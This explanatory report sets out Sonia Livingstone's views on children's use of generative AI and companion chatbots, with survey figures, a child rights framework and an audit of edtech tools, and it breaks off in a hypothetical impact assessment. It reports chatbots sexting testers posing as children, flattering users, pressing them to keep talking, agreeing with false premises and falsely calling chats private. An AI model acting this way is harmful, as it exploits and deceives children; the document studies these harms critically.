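# Sonia Livingstone on generative AI and companion chatbots used by children

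## Who Sonia Livingstone is and how she judges technology for children

Sonia Livingstone is a social psychologist at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) who studies children's use of digital media. Her recent work covers generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. It also covers AI companions, which are chatbots designed or used as friends, partners or confidants. She judges both against the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (the Convention), which covers everyone under 18. That standard includes safety, privacy, play, access to information and a say in decisions.

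Her LSE staff profile, *Sonia Livingstone*, credits her with 23 books on media audiences, especially children, and with advising the UK government, the European Commission and UNICEF, among others. She also founded EU Kids Online, according to Digital Youth's *Professor Sonia Livingstone*. Elisabeth Staksrud of the University of Oslo now coordinates the network, whose national research teams have studied European children's internet use since 2006. For its report on generative AI, EU Kids Online (2026) surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries and interviewed 244 teenagers in 15. Livingstone helped design the questionnaire and the interviews, but Staksrud and six colleagues wrote the report and drew its conclusions.

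Livingstone distrusts both alarm and enthusiasm about new technology. In *AI and Children's Rights*, Livingstone and Shekhawat (2024) noted that calls to ban ChatGPT from schools began as soon as OpenAI released it in November 2022, before anyone had weighed its possible benefits for children or asked children about it. They called the reaction a media panic. Interviewed for *Protecting children in the age of AI*, an article by the UN regional information centre UNRIC, Livingstone said she had seen no decline in young people's critical thinking in recent years, "let alone a decline attributable to uses of AI". Yet she and Shekhawat were just as critical of companies selling classroom technology. They found the research on its promised benefits "oddly unconvincing", and they doubted that the gains from profiling pupils' emotions could justify the amount of personal data it requires.

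In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed Livingstone to the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Its 40 members serve until February 2029 and will publish a yearly assessment of the technology's opportunities, risks and effects, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. Livingstone sits in the working group on human rights, information and democracy, and told the UN Regional Information Centre (UNRIC) that she wants the panel to consult children around the world. The United Nations' *Panel Members* also lists researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, so a panel report is a poor guide to Livingstone's own views on children and chatbots.

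### The Digital Futures for Children centre and 5Rights

She publishes much of her work on AI through the Digital Futures for Children centre, which she directs. It is a joint research centre of LSE and 5Rights Foundation, a campaign group. Beeban Kidron, a film-maker and member of the House of Lords, started 5Rights as a campaign in 2012, and it became a foundation in 2018. 5Rights says in its *About us* that it has never taken money from technology companies.

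Digital Futures for Children and 5Rights are close. The centre names 5Rights and LSE's Department of Media and Communications as its funders. Kidron chairs 5Rights and, according to 5Rights Foundation's *New 5Rights-LSE Research Centre to Shape Digital Futures for Children*, the centre too. At the launch, Livingstone presented the combination as a strength, with LSE bringing research capacity and 5Rights "advocacy for systemic change". 5Rights Foundation's *Digital Futures for Children centre* describes the centre's purpose as supporting "an evidence base for advocacy".

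The centre is open about this arrangement, which does not make its findings wrong. But the research has a funder with policy goals, which is a good reason to compare the findings with those of researchers elsewhere. 5Rights also uses the centre's research in its campaigns. *Growing up in the Online World*, the 5Rights Foundation's response to a 2026 UK government consultation on children's online lives, repeatedly cites a study that Steve Wood wrote for the centre. It uses the study to support 5Rights' own demands, including a legal minimum age of 13 for social media.

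Those demands come from 5Rights, and the study is Wood's. Livingstone gives her own views in interviews and essays, and she has co-written some of the centre's reports. *Children's rights in the age of generative AI* (Stoilova, Livingstone and Atabey, 2025), for example, drew on interviews with children in Brazil, India, Kenya and Thailand. The centre, 5Rights, the UN's human rights office and several other bodies jointly ran the consultation behind 5Rights Foundation's *Me & AI*, in which more than 1,100 children from 49 countries gave their views on AI.

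### Generative AI and AI companions

Developers train generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, on very large amounts of existing material. The systems learn patterns in that material, such as which words tend to follow which, and use them to build a new answer to each request by prediction. A fluent answer can therefore be false.

AI companions run on the same technology, but their makers present it differently. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes products in which users talk to a ready-made character or one they create, such as a friend, a romantic partner or an anime figure. The characters have distinct personalities and tend to be highly affirming, and users can form a one-sided bond that resembles a human relationship. *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025) also describes apps that offer a chatbot as a therapist.

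The difference between companion and general-purpose chatbots is clear in principle but often disappears in use, because a child can confide in any program that answers in sentences. McStay (2026) argues in *Intimate Functionality* that teenagers overwhelmingly choose ChatGPT for this and treat it as a confidant rather than as a romantic partner. In a British survey by the charity Internet Matters, about a third of the children who used chatbots said it was like talking to a friend. The charity's *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are* points out that many of the popular products were not built for that.

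Companies have also put chatbots inside apps that children already had. EU Kids Online lists Snapchat, whose chatbot is called My AI, along with Instagram, Roblox and the language-learning app Duolingo. *AI literacy in an unequal world*, by Mariya Stoilova (LSE) and Livingstone, adds WhatsApp, Google Search and some experimental mental health services. A child who opens Snapchat to message a classmate finds the chatbot there too, without having chosen to get an AI companion. EU Kids Online argues that this kind of integration gives children less choice about whether and how to use the technology.

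The definition of an AI companion affects both usage figures and the reach of laws. eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator, found that 79% of children aged 10 to 17 had used an AI companion or assistant, but only 8% had used a companion specifically. UNRIC's article applies the term even to Alexa and Siri. A law that covers only products sold as companions will miss the homework chatbot that a child talks to late at night, but one that covers every program capable of comforting a child will include nearly all chatbots. Olunrewaju, in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*, finds that companionship and emotional support are common uses of dedicated companion apps, general-purpose chatbots and chatbots built into other platforms.

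### The child rights approach

Livingstone judges all of these products against the Convention and against *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights*, in which the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child (2021) explains how to apply the Convention online. The Committee wrote the comment after consulting governments, experts and 709 children in 28 countries, and Livingstone supported the drafting.

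General comment No. 25 creates no new rights. In it the Committee sets out what the existing ones require of governments when children go online, and what governments should in turn require of companies. The duties reach any business that has children among its users, whether or not it set out to attract them. That point is important for chatbots, since a company cannot put its product outside the Convention's concern by describing it as a tool for adults. Several rights bear on a chatbot, and the Committee gives each of them some practical content:

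- Protection from harm and exploitation: a company can contribute to violence against children through the way it designs and runs a service. Governments should stop businesses from targeting children with techniques that put commercial interests ahead of the child's, such as highly persuasive or gambling-like features.
- Privacy: personal data include information about a child's emotions, health and relationships. Parents may monitor a child, but only in proportion to the risk and with regard to the child's growing maturity.
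- Information: children should be able to find varied, good-quality information, including some that is free of commercial and political interests.
- Expression: filters and other restrictions must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Under the neighbouring right to freedom of thought, governments should make sure that nobody uses automated systems to influence children's behaviour or emotions.
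- Play: children should have the chance to experiment with technology in their free time, and age ratings should not shut them out of the digital environment as a whole.
- Being heard: companies should engage with children while they develop products and give weight to what children tell them.
- Best interests: the child's interests are a primary consideration in design as well as in regulation, and whoever assesses them must look at all the child's rights and be open about the criteria.

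The Committee published the document in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT's release. It lists artificial intelligence among the technologies it covers but has no passage on chatbots, so readers have to interpret how it applies to AI companions. For example, when the Committee warned about influence over emotions, it had in mind practices such as software that infers a child's mood. Read literally, the warning would also condemn a chatbot that cheers up a sad child, but the Committee probably did not mean that.

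### A lonely 14-year-old

Suppose a 14-year-old girl has changed schools, has made no friends yet and talks to a companion app for an hour each evening. When she tells it things she tells nobody else, she is using her right to expression, and inventing its character is a kind of play. When she asks it about sex or feeling low, she is looking for information, and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child reports that adolescents especially wanted confidential help online with such matters. But the Committee also wants professionals or people with suitable training to provide that help, under regulated oversight, and a companion app gives her no assurance of either.

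Her parents could read the conversations. They might discover something urgent, since Firmino and Vosloo mention reports of companion bots that dismissed a teenager's suicidal thoughts. But they would also end her privacy, and the Committee warns that careless monitoring can keep a child from reaching a helpline or searching for sensitive information. They could delete the app instead, which would stop the company from collecting what she confides but leave her alone in the evenings until somebody found her better company. If they do nothing, they respect her choice, but the Committee says digital devices should not replace contact with other people, and a company that earns more the longer she uses the app has little reason to encourage that contact.

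The approach covers more than harm. Someone who looked only for harm would record the bad advice and the data collection, but would miss what the girl gets from the app, what she would lose without it, and whether somebody could build a service that gave her the same comfort on better terms. Livingstone and Shekhawat also want guidance on AI to go beyond avoiding damage and to spell out the "still-vague and insufficiently evidenced presumption" that the technology will benefit all children fairly. A company that says its chatbot relieves loneliness should be able to show that it does, and for which children.

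A weakness of this approach is that the Committee does not rank the rights, so two people who both accept the Convention could disagree about what to do for this girl. The 5Rights Foundation admits "inherent trade-offs" between privacy and safety and between autonomy and protection, and asks for deliberate decisions about them rather than a formula. Still, some of the conflicts in her case come from the product and would shrink if the company changed it. An app that kept fewer records would threaten her privacy less, and one that put her in touch with a trained adult when she was in danger would give her parents less reason to monitor her conversations.

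### Livingstone's position

Livingstone thinks that children gain something from AI tools, but that companies and governments should be responsible for making them safe. She told UNRIC that AI-assisted learning has helped to overcome disadvantages linked to disability, though she wants more research on this. Of AI tools more generally, she said, "It's promising, but I'm not going to say it's beneficial as of yet." She thinks developers often fail to anticipate children as users, and she is concerned that educationalists and child specialists are not the ones developing the tools. She and Shekhawat urged policymakers to build children's rights into the commissioning, development and use of AI and to apply child rights impact assessments, which are structured checks of a product's effects on those rights. In LSE's *Children and young people across the world call for safer, fairer AI* (2025),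 she said that children's experiences "deserve to be heard" by governments and by the influential American AI companies. In an essay on resilience, Livingstone (2026) warned of a world without checks and balances in which commerce provides the infrastructure of private and public life. She calls AI toolkits for parents a priority, and until parents have them, she advises them to talk with their children and listen to them, so that a child in trouble wants to come to them.

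## Her concerns about emotional dependence, manipulation and unsafe content, and the evidence for them

Livingstone gave her clearest warning about AI companions in April 2026, in The Independent's *Should parents worry about their children using AI?* Citing research that the newspaper did not name, she said that a growing number of children are making friends with AI, feel "seen" by it and prefer it to human contact. She called this "very worrying" and blamed the products, saying that "the AI is programmed to flatter the child" and to hold the child's attention. She added that its advice may be good, bad or "frankly dangerous".

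She also told UNRIC that people use AI to make sexual abuse material, to find new ways of approaching children, and to run "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. She said organisations that deal with such abuse report that offenders are making and sharing more of this material. This danger is separate from a child's attachment to a chatbot, and even a child who has never used AI can be a victim, because a stranger or a classmate needs only a photograph. Another expert in the Independent's article, Mhairi Aitken of the non-profit Our AI Collective, described classmates doing this and said that girls are much more likely to be the targets.

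In the same UNRIC interview, Livingstone said we don't know whether companion chatbots are changing children's understanding of what a human is, or whether they are damaging mental health in ways that will appear in 10 or 20 years.

Her alarm is consistent with this admission, because a parent can reasonably worry about an app that gives dangerous advice tonight without knowing what ten years of using it would do. It is also clear without a long study that a fake nude hurts the girl it depicts. But the admission limits what she can claim about companions. Their design may be a good reason for caution, but it is not evidence that they have harmed children's mental health. In its March 2026 guidance on screen use for under-fives, the UK government similarly advised parents to keep young children away from AI tools, toys and chatbots until more is known. Livingstone sat on the scientific review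 panel for that guidance. A toddler loses little by waiting, but a 15-year-old who already uses ChatGPT for schoolwork would lose more.

### How a companion's design could create dependence

Emotional dependence here means reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that a child finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other people. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, combines published research with expert opinion on how this might happen to teenagers, and Firmino and Vosloo describe the features of the apps themselves. Put together, their accounts suggest how the 14-year-old who has changed schools could come to depend on her companion app:

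1. Human-like persona. She chooses the character's face, hair and temperament, and it talks to her in a human voice. She knows that it is software but still feels that somebody is there. Many teenagers hold both ideas at once, according to Neugnot-Cerioli.
2. Memory. The app stores what she said about her old school and brings it up the next evening. Each confidence makes the app easier to talk to than a classmate who knows nothing about her.
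3. Agreement. When she complains about a girl in her class, the app takes her side, where a friend might tell her that she had been unfair. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that teenagers learn from such friction, because an unexpected reaction makes them rethink what they had assumed. A girl who gets used to constant approval may find real classmates harder work.
4. Unprompted messages. Some apps send texts, voice notes or "selfies" without waiting for the user to write, and describe feelings of their own. She may start to go back because the character seems to miss her.
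5. Constant availability. The app answers at two in the morning, when any friend would be asleep, so she has less reason to wait for a person.

If using the app leaves a child spending less time with other people, she may become lonelier and so have more reason to open it. Some companies sell virtual flowers, chocolates and cars for users to give to their companions, which lets the companies make money directly from users' attachment.

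Livingstone's word "programmed" is slightly misleading if it suggests that engineers write an explicit rule to flatter users. Developers tune chatbots partly on what users like, and people tend to like agreement. Neugnot-Cerioli compares this to social media feeds, where companies treat likes and viewing time as signs of value. The effect on the child is much the same either way. Francesco, a 17-year-old Italian interviewed by EU Kids Online (2026), once asked a chatbot why the front brake is on the right, although he knew it was on the left. The chatbot gave him a convincing explanation instead of correcting him.

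There is some evidence for individual links in this chain. Neugnot-Cerioli cites Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), who found that adolescents rated chatbots with a warmer, more personal style as more human-like. Adolescents with poorer relationships and more stress and anxiety were especially drawn to this style. In a four-week study, Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how personal a chatbot's style was, and adults who used the more personal versions showed growing signs of attachment. Fang and colleagues (2025) found that people who spent more time each day with a chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it, but lonely people may have used it more. Nobody has yet shown the whole sequence in children, and Neugnot-Cerioli warns that results from adults may not carry over to them.

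Livingstone's part in this work was small. Neugnot-Cerioli, of Everyone.AI, is the only author and lists Livingstone among 21 contributors. At a two-day workshop with technology companies, child-safety groups and academics, Livingstone gave a talk on the rights at stake when AI "passes as human".

In one exercise there, participants compared two replies to a girl whose best friend gets jealous. Both contained the same sensible advice, but in one of them the chatbot also claimed to have been through the same thing at her age and asked her to report back on what the friend said. Participants judged that version riskier. They also agreed on several limits for users under 18:

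- no romantic or sexual role-play
- no suggestion that only the chatbot understands the user
- no ambiguity about whether the user is talking to a machine
- no systematic flattery
- no tricks to keep a user from leaving
- cautious answers when the chatbot knows little about the situation
- a clear route to human help when a user mentions self-harm

The workshop participants did not settle how warm a chatbot may sound, or whether the same standards should apply to general-purpose chatbots that teenagers use in private. The second question matters a great deal because most use is of that kind. Neugnot-Cerioli states that the workshop produced no causal proof of long-term effects. It recorded what specialists expect to be harmful. Livingstone attended, but the workshop's list of limits is not her own statement.

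### How companion apps responded to a child

Firmino and Vosloo discuss Samia Firmino's thesis research at the Geneva Graduate Institute. She spent a year studying more than 100 companion apps and analysed 11 of them in depth. She told the apps she tested that she was a child. Most of their responses raised serious safety concerns, and some chatbots began explicit sexual conversations immediately. One acknowledged that this was illegal, then expressed a desire for sex and started sexting anyway. Others gave incoherent replies. Only one did well, asking her age, adjusting its answers and urging her to report harmful behaviour.

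Most of the apps also had minimal access checks, such as a declared age or an email address, and several let anyone start as a guest. Firmino found a strong gender bias. About 28% of the apps featured hyper-feminised characters designed for romance or sex, while only about 1% offered male equivalents. She fears this teaches boys to see women as people to control and pressures girls to match an impossible standard, though she studied the apps and not their effects on children.

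Firmino's test is better evidence for Livingstone's phrase "frankly dangerous" than any theory of attachment. An app that sexts with a user who has just said she is a child is unsafe, whether or not she becomes dependent on it. But the test covered only 11 apps and could not show how many children get such replies. Companies may also have changed their products since UNICEF published the interview in July 2025. Brewster and colleagues (2025), whom Neugnot-Cerioli cites, tested how consumer chatbots respond to teenagers in a health crisis. They also found inconsistent safeguards and were particularly concerned about companion products.

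### How many children use chatbots for company

The newest British figures accompany *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) says that both children and adults are turning to chatbots for companionship. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 35% of the children who use chatbots use them daily, and that more than half use them for homework or hobbies.

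Herbert, Lister and colleagues surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026 for *Talking to machines* (2026), a study for the Australian regulator eSafety. EU Kids Online ran its survey between April and November 2025, mostly in schools. UNRIC gives that survey's upper age as 17, but only EU Kids Online's interviews included 17-year-olds. The charity Internet Matters based *Me, Myself, & AI* (2025) on a survey of 1,000 British children.

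| Survey | Any use | Use for company or support |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, UK | 81% of ages 11–17, past six months | 9% of users aged 8–17, for company or someone to talk to |
| EU Kids Online, 17 countries | 72% of ages 9–16, past month | 15% of all children, to talk about worries and get advice |
| Herbert and colleagues, Australia | 79% of ages 10–17, ever | 22% of users, to chat about feelings or challenges; 5% of users, for company or to feel less lonely |
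| Internet Matters, UK | 64% of ages 9–17 | 16% of vulnerable children, because they wanted a friend |

EU Kids Online's 15% is a share of all children. Among those who use generative AI, the figure is about a fifth, similar to the Australian 22%. One team asked about the past month and the other about any time, but both found that a sizeable minority of users talk to a chatbot about their troubles. Far fewer say they want company. Children can use a chatbot for support without replacing friends, for example by asking ChatGPT how to make up with a friend.

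The type of product is also a poor guide to whether children use it for personal or social purposes. Half of the Australian children who had used an assistant such as ChatGPT had used it this way, compared with 45% of those who had used a dedicated companion. The researchers suspect that some children did not want to admit to personal uses of companions, or that the questions missed some of these uses. Companion users were more likely to role-play, flirt or chat about their interests, while assistant users more often wanted advice.

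Livingstone's claim that some children prefer AI to people has some support. Internet Matters found that 15% of the children who had used chatbots would rather talk to one than to a real person, which is roughly one in ten of all the children in the survey. The charity recorded only this stated preference and did not measure whether these children saw less of their friends. Her claim that the number is growing is plausible, given how fast chatbots have spread, but it is harder to check. EU Kids Online first asked about generative AI in 2025, so it has no earlier figures for comparison.

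The network is noticeably calmer than Livingstone was in the Independent, concluding that generative AI is "not yet a dominant source" of personal or emotional support for most children. But the share of children who had talked to AI about their worries ranged from 3% in Ireland to 24% in Italy. In Australia, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion, compared with 7% of children without a disability. Among sexually diverse teenagers the figure was 27%, though only 96 of them took part. Companions could therefore matter a great deal to these groups even if they hardly matter to most children.

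### What children say they get from it

Stoilova and colleagues drew on the interviews in the global South from the centre's RIGHTS.AI project, which explored what 13- to 17-year-olds do with generative AI and what they expect, hope for and fear from it. Media and Learning's *RIGHTS.AI research project* lists among the key findings that generative AI has become a normal part of daily life. Most of the survey data come from Europe, North America and Australia, so the project adds experiences from elsewhere, but a qualitative study cannot establish how common they are.

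EU Kids Online worked with the centre on its own interviews with teenagers of the same ages. Some of them described turning to chatbots when they were lonely, worried or unable to sleep. Nicola, a 15-year-old from Italy, chatted with ChatGPT on summer nights to keep himself company. Ethan, 15, from the UK, thought a chatbot could fill in while his friends were on holiday. A 15-year-old Latvian girl enjoyed talking to an imitation of her favourite actor because she knew she would never meet him. None of this sounds like dependence.

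The interviewees gave practical reasons for asking a chatbot about relationships: it would not gossip or later use a confession against them, it was always available, and it could offer an outside view of a quarrel. Marika, a 16-year-old from Poland, found it easier to confide in something that is not alive. Some also saw limits. Carol, 14, from Spain, said she asks real people as well. Tine, 13, from Norway, flirted with a chatbot to find out how far it would go and concluded that it is not supposed to be anyone's boyfriend or girlfriend. The researchers interviewed only teenagers who already used generative AI at least occasionally, so the sample probably leaves out children who tried it and then stayed away.

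Other benefits have little to do with company. Andrea, a 15-year-old from Norway with dyslexia, said that AI helps her by shortening texts and simplifying their wording. In Australia, 85% of users said that a chatbot had at some point made them feel something positive. For 45% this included feeling liked, valued or accepted, which is close to what Livingstone means by feeling "seen". She treats that feeling as a warning sign, but it may also be a relief to a child who finds little acceptance elsewhere. Li and colleagues (2023), whose review Neugnot-Cerioli cites, found that conversational programs can reduce depression and distress in some settings, although most of the studies they reviewed were short and paid little attention to safety.

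### Bad experiences and measured harm

Of the Australian children who had used a chatbot, 20% reported at least one potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. Herbert and colleagues asked about several behaviours that match Livingstone's concern about manipulation. Among users, 8% said a chatbot had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, 5% said it had suggested that only it understood them, and 4% said it had suggested they would not be okay without it. Altogether, 13% reported some form of controlling behaviour, and 6% reported receiving harmful advice. Among teenage users, 7% had received nude or sexual images or had chatted about kissing or sex, but the researchers do not know how many had asked for this.

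These figures show that the behaviours happen outside the laboratory, but they do not separate companions from assistants. A child who said that a chatbot "tried to make you keep talking" might have used a companion that begged her to stay, or a homework assistant that ended every answer with another question. A bad interaction also does not necessarily mean that a child was harmed. Almost half of users (47%) had felt something negative, but the most common feeling was confusion, which an unclear explanation of algebra can cause.

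Harm from advice can be hard to see, even for the child who receives it. Kathy, a 17-year-old from Malta, told the EU Kids Online interviewers that she had asked a chatbot to reassure her about pains in her chest. She said it replied that she was going to be fine and that nothing could happen. She laughed as she told the story, and she may well have been fine, but the chatbot had no basis for saying so. In surveys, children can report only the harmful advice that they recognised as harmful.

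Self-reports have other weaknesses. eSafety recruited children through their parents, so a child might not have reported using a companion that she was hiding from them. Fewer than half of the parents whose children had used a companion knew about it. The true figures for company and sexual content could therefore be higher than reported. They could also be lower, because the parents came from a commercial panel of volunteers for online research, and such families may use more technology than others.

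The evidence on sexual images is weaker still. EU Kids Online found that 4% of children had created a deepfake, a realistic fake image or video, in the past month, and contrasts this low figure with public fears of widespread misuse. But 4% is equivalent to one child in a class of 25, and the question did not separate a joke video of a friend from a fake nude. It also counted the children who made deepfakes, not those who appeared in them, and one maker can have many victims. It would not capture adult offenders, who are part of the problem Livingstone described to UNRIC. Her claim about abuse material rests instead on reports from the organisations that deal with it.

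The main difficulty with the evidence on emotional dependence is distinguishing cause from effect. Australian children with a mental health condition used companions more often, but the researchers questioned each child only once. Companions may have made some of them worse, or children who were already struggling may have sought someone to talk to, and both could be true of the same child. To test these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same children for years, or compare groups who use warmer and cooler versions of the same chatbot.

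Bastani and colleagues (2024), also cited by Neugnot-Cerioli, compared two versions of an AI tutor for high-school mathematics students. Students who used a version like ordinary ChatGPT did better on practice problems but worse once they lost access to it. A version that gave hints largely avoided this problem. These students relied on the chatbot for help with mathematics rather than for friendship, but the experiment shows that design can change how much people depend on a chatbot.

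UNRIC reported that the UN panel on which Livingstone sits would prepare an initial report for a summit in Geneva in July 2026. Researchers studying companion chatbots will need data that companies rarely share. They will also have to work quickly, because a new version of a model can make findings out of date within months, as Neugnot-Cerioli notes.

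## Children's data and the case for child rights impact assessment

Livingstone's complaint about data applies more widely than her worry about companions, because it covers even a child who uses a chatbot only for homework. She told The Independent that AI is "hoovering up" data about children. She said it builds a profile of each child, then targets them with advertisements, content and even advice. She made an exception for children who use AI only through school. UNRIC reported the same charge against models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which she said take the data "without consent, without consideration" and without regard for the fact that it comes from children.

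OpenAI said in the Independent's article that it does not actively seek out personal information to train its models, and that it does not use public information on the internet to build profiles of people, advertise to them, target them or sell their data. This reply does not cover what a child types into ChatGPT, which is probably what most parents would worry about. OpenAI could store a girl's account of her parents' divorce, for example, without breaking any of these promises.

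Outside researchers can test part of Livingstone's charge by checking which advertising companies a product contacts, what choices it offers a child and whether it works as the privacy policy promises. They cannot see what the company does with the data afterwards, so they can rarely show that it has built a profile or used one to shape its advice.

### An audit of five tools

*A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech* (Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone, 2025), funded by 5Rights, examined five generative AI products used for education in the UK. There is no official list of the AI tools in British schools, so the team asked teachers and other specialists what they saw in use. It then chose five different kinds of product for which it could check at least some of the company's claims.

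| Tool | Why the team chose it | Main benefits it found |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Children use its characters for study and emotional support, and classroom products are adding similar ones | Creative writing, language practice and help with stress, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal |
| Grammarly | Very widely used for writing outside school; schools also use its AI and plagiarism detectors | Clearer and more accurate writing, especially in a second language |
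| MagicSchool AI | Offers more than 80 tools for teachers and 50 for pupils | Help with lesson planning and with material for pupils with learning disabilities |
| Microsoft Copilot | Built into Microsoft 365, which most schools already have | Summaries, translations and simpler versions of difficult texts |
| Mind's Eye | The only generative AI tool the team found among assistive technologies | Children who cannot draw or type can make pictures, for example by moving their eyes |

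The researchers used what they called a sociolegal method, comparing what the law and a company's own policies require with what the product does in use. They read marketing material, terms of service and privacy policies, and searched for independent research. They also opened accounts as children of different ages and ran Ghostery, a program that lists the tracking companies active on a web page. They did this in December 2024 and February 2025 and repeated it in August 2025. They consulted 16 specialists and held a workshop with 14- to 21-year-olds from 5Rights' youth network.

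They judged each tool against 18 rights, or groups of related rights, in the Convention. For data, they also used the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, a set of 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use.

Of the 90 judgments, only four were clearly positive. Grammarly and Mind's Eye supported free expression, and Mind's Eye also supported play and the rights of disabled children. All five tools failed on privacy, commercial exploitation, access to remedies and helping children to know their rights. The team did not have enough evidence to decide 35 cases, including the right to be heard for every tool, so it goes too far when it states in its summary that companies largely excluded children's perspectives from design.

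### What the team found at Character.AI

Character.AI lets users talk to characters modelled on real or fictional people. The company presents it mainly as entertainment but mentions education among its aims. Teachers reported that pupils used it as an informal coach, for instance to help them word a text message or cope with nerves before an exam. Because of such uses, Atabey and colleagues warned that excluding children could restrict their freedom of expression.

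They still judged that the product failed on seven of the 18 rights, including safety, health and privacy, and that it clearly supported none. One of their main objections is to its imitation of empathy. Emotional dependence is also a privacy problem, because a child who feels understood may keep talking and reveal more than she meant to, which gives the company more data to exploit.

In their own tests, the researchers found commercial tracking that went beyond the company's privacy policy, and no setting that let a child refuse commercial use of her data. They also found no child-friendly prompt to take a break and no way for a child to report a problem and get help.

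Much of their evidence about safety is second-hand. It includes a lawsuit that followed a teenager's suicide, reviews in app stores, posts on Reddit and an investigation by The Telegraph, whose reporter posed as a child and received instructions for committing murder. The reporter's test is direct evidence of a dangerous answer, but a lawsuit contains allegations and people who post reviews are not a representative sample. The team observed the tracking itself, although it describes Character.AI's trackers only in a footnote, while it prints screenshots for three of the other tools.

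### What it found at the other four

The results for MagicSchool AI undermine Livingstone's exception for school use. The team opened an account as a 12-year-old with an assignment to do. The site switched on advertising and analytics cookies by default, and Ghostery listed trackers from Amazon, Google Ads and Intercom. When the researchers followed Intercom's connections, they found advertisers for erotic and "friend finder" sites. These connections do not show what information about the child, if any, reached those advertisers. But a pupil whose teacher sets work on the platform can hardly refuse to use it. Livingstone had already co-written this audit when she made the exception.

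MagicSchool's support chatbot also told a pupil that their conversation was private, although schools can read these chats. When a researcher posed as a British child with suicidal thoughts, the chatbot gave American helpline numbers. Grammarly's chatbot handled a similar message well, giving British emergency numbers and advising the child to talk to a trusted adult.

Grammarly handled data worse. The researchers opened a student account and opted out of optional tracking, but still saw an advertisement for Grammarly while using ChatGPT. They also found trackers from Google, Facebook and LinkedIn, although Grammarly had promised not to use data from education accounts commercially. A child who opened an account in Türkiye and then moved to the UK would have to find and change a setting to stop Grammarly from using her data for its own purposes.

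Ghostery detected advertising trackers on Copilot's website too, but Microsoft did not seem to sell the data for advertising or train its models on it. The team relied for other risks on an assessment by SURF, a Dutch technology cooperative for education, which reported that Copilot invented personal data and that logging was extensive. SURF had not considered children, because Microsoft then offered the service only to adults. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that it would open Copilot to users aged 13 and over, without publishing a child rights impact assessment.

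Mind's Eye runs only as an app, so the researchers could not use Ghostery on it. They relied instead on the privacy policy of its maker, Smartbox. The policy allows the company to share children's data with related companies in the US and the EU but does not explain why. The researchers also cite a boy who wanted the word "kick" when the word prediction repeatedly suggested "kill" or "kiss".

Atabey and colleagues concluded that none of the five companies fully complied with UK data protection law. An announcement of the work, also headed *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech*, goes further, stating that all five shared children's data in breach of that law. The audit's appendix supports this for four of the tools but marks Copilot's data sharing only as a caution. These are the researchers' judgments, not those of a regulator or a court. The audit quotes the companies' published claims,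 and the team invited corrections, but it includes no reply from any company to its findings.

For these five products, the audit largely supports what Livingstone says about consent and commercial tracking. It provides no evidence that anyone used a child's profile to target advice at that child, and it did not examine ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

### What has changed at Character.AI

Character.AI has changed a great deal since the audit. In October 2025, after several lawsuits, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day, and then lower the limit. It also promised an age-checking system. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes the replacement, a visual format in which teenagers choose how the characters and plot develop. Without open-ended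 chat, teenagers have much less opportunity to confide in a character.

Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages. A guide on Hwb, the Welsh education platform, warns that users enter their own date of birth and can easily give a false one. The guide describes the ban as still in preparation, so it may predate the new checks.

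A year later the company was bankrupt, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, the blogger Markus Brinsa reports a $10 million bid for the app and its users' stored conversations. The offer depends on transferring those records without asking users again. Ending open-ended chat does not by itself delete old conversations, so if a sale went through on those terms, a company that a teenager had never heard of could own what she told a character at 15.

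### How a child rights impact assessment works

A company that had asked early on what would happen to these records might have kept fewer of them. Livingstone wants companies to ask such questions before they release a product. Mukherjee, Pothong and Livingstone (2021), in *Child Rights Impact Assessment*, explain that governments first used these assessments to predict how a law, policy or budget would affect children. They propose that companies do the same for digital products. Each company would carry out its own assessment, with evidence from children and outside experts. It would start as early as possible in the design and check the actual effects after release.

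UK companies must already carry out a data protection impact assessment when their use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. The company asks whether it needs the data and how to reduce the risks of using it. A child rights impact assessment covers all of a child's rights, including play and health, and covers benefits as well as harms. The two overlap because, under the Age Appropriate Design Code, companies should consider risks to children's rights when they assess their use of data. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the data protection assessment could therefore be a way to enforce the child rights assessment, if its criteria include children's rights.

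The following example is an illustration and does not describe a real product. A company is designing a companion app for teenagers. The character remembers what users confide and sends the first message if they have been away for a day. The company might work through the eight steps described by Mukherjee and colleagues like this:

1. Core questions. The assessors list the rights that the two features could affect, including privacy, health, expression, play and protection from exploitation.
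2. Screening. Teenagers will tell the app secrets, so the assessors decide that it needs a full assessment.
3. Scoping. They find out what the app stores, who can read it and whether managers have targets for daily use. They discover that nobody has set a date for deleting anything.
4. Evidence and consultation. They read the research and talk to teenagers, including some who are lonely. Several like not having to explain their family again. Others say that a message reading "I missed you" made them feel guilty.
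5. Assessment. Memory makes it easier for a user to express herself, but exposes her if somebody leaks or sells the records. An unprompted message may cheer her up or draw her back when she had meant to stop.
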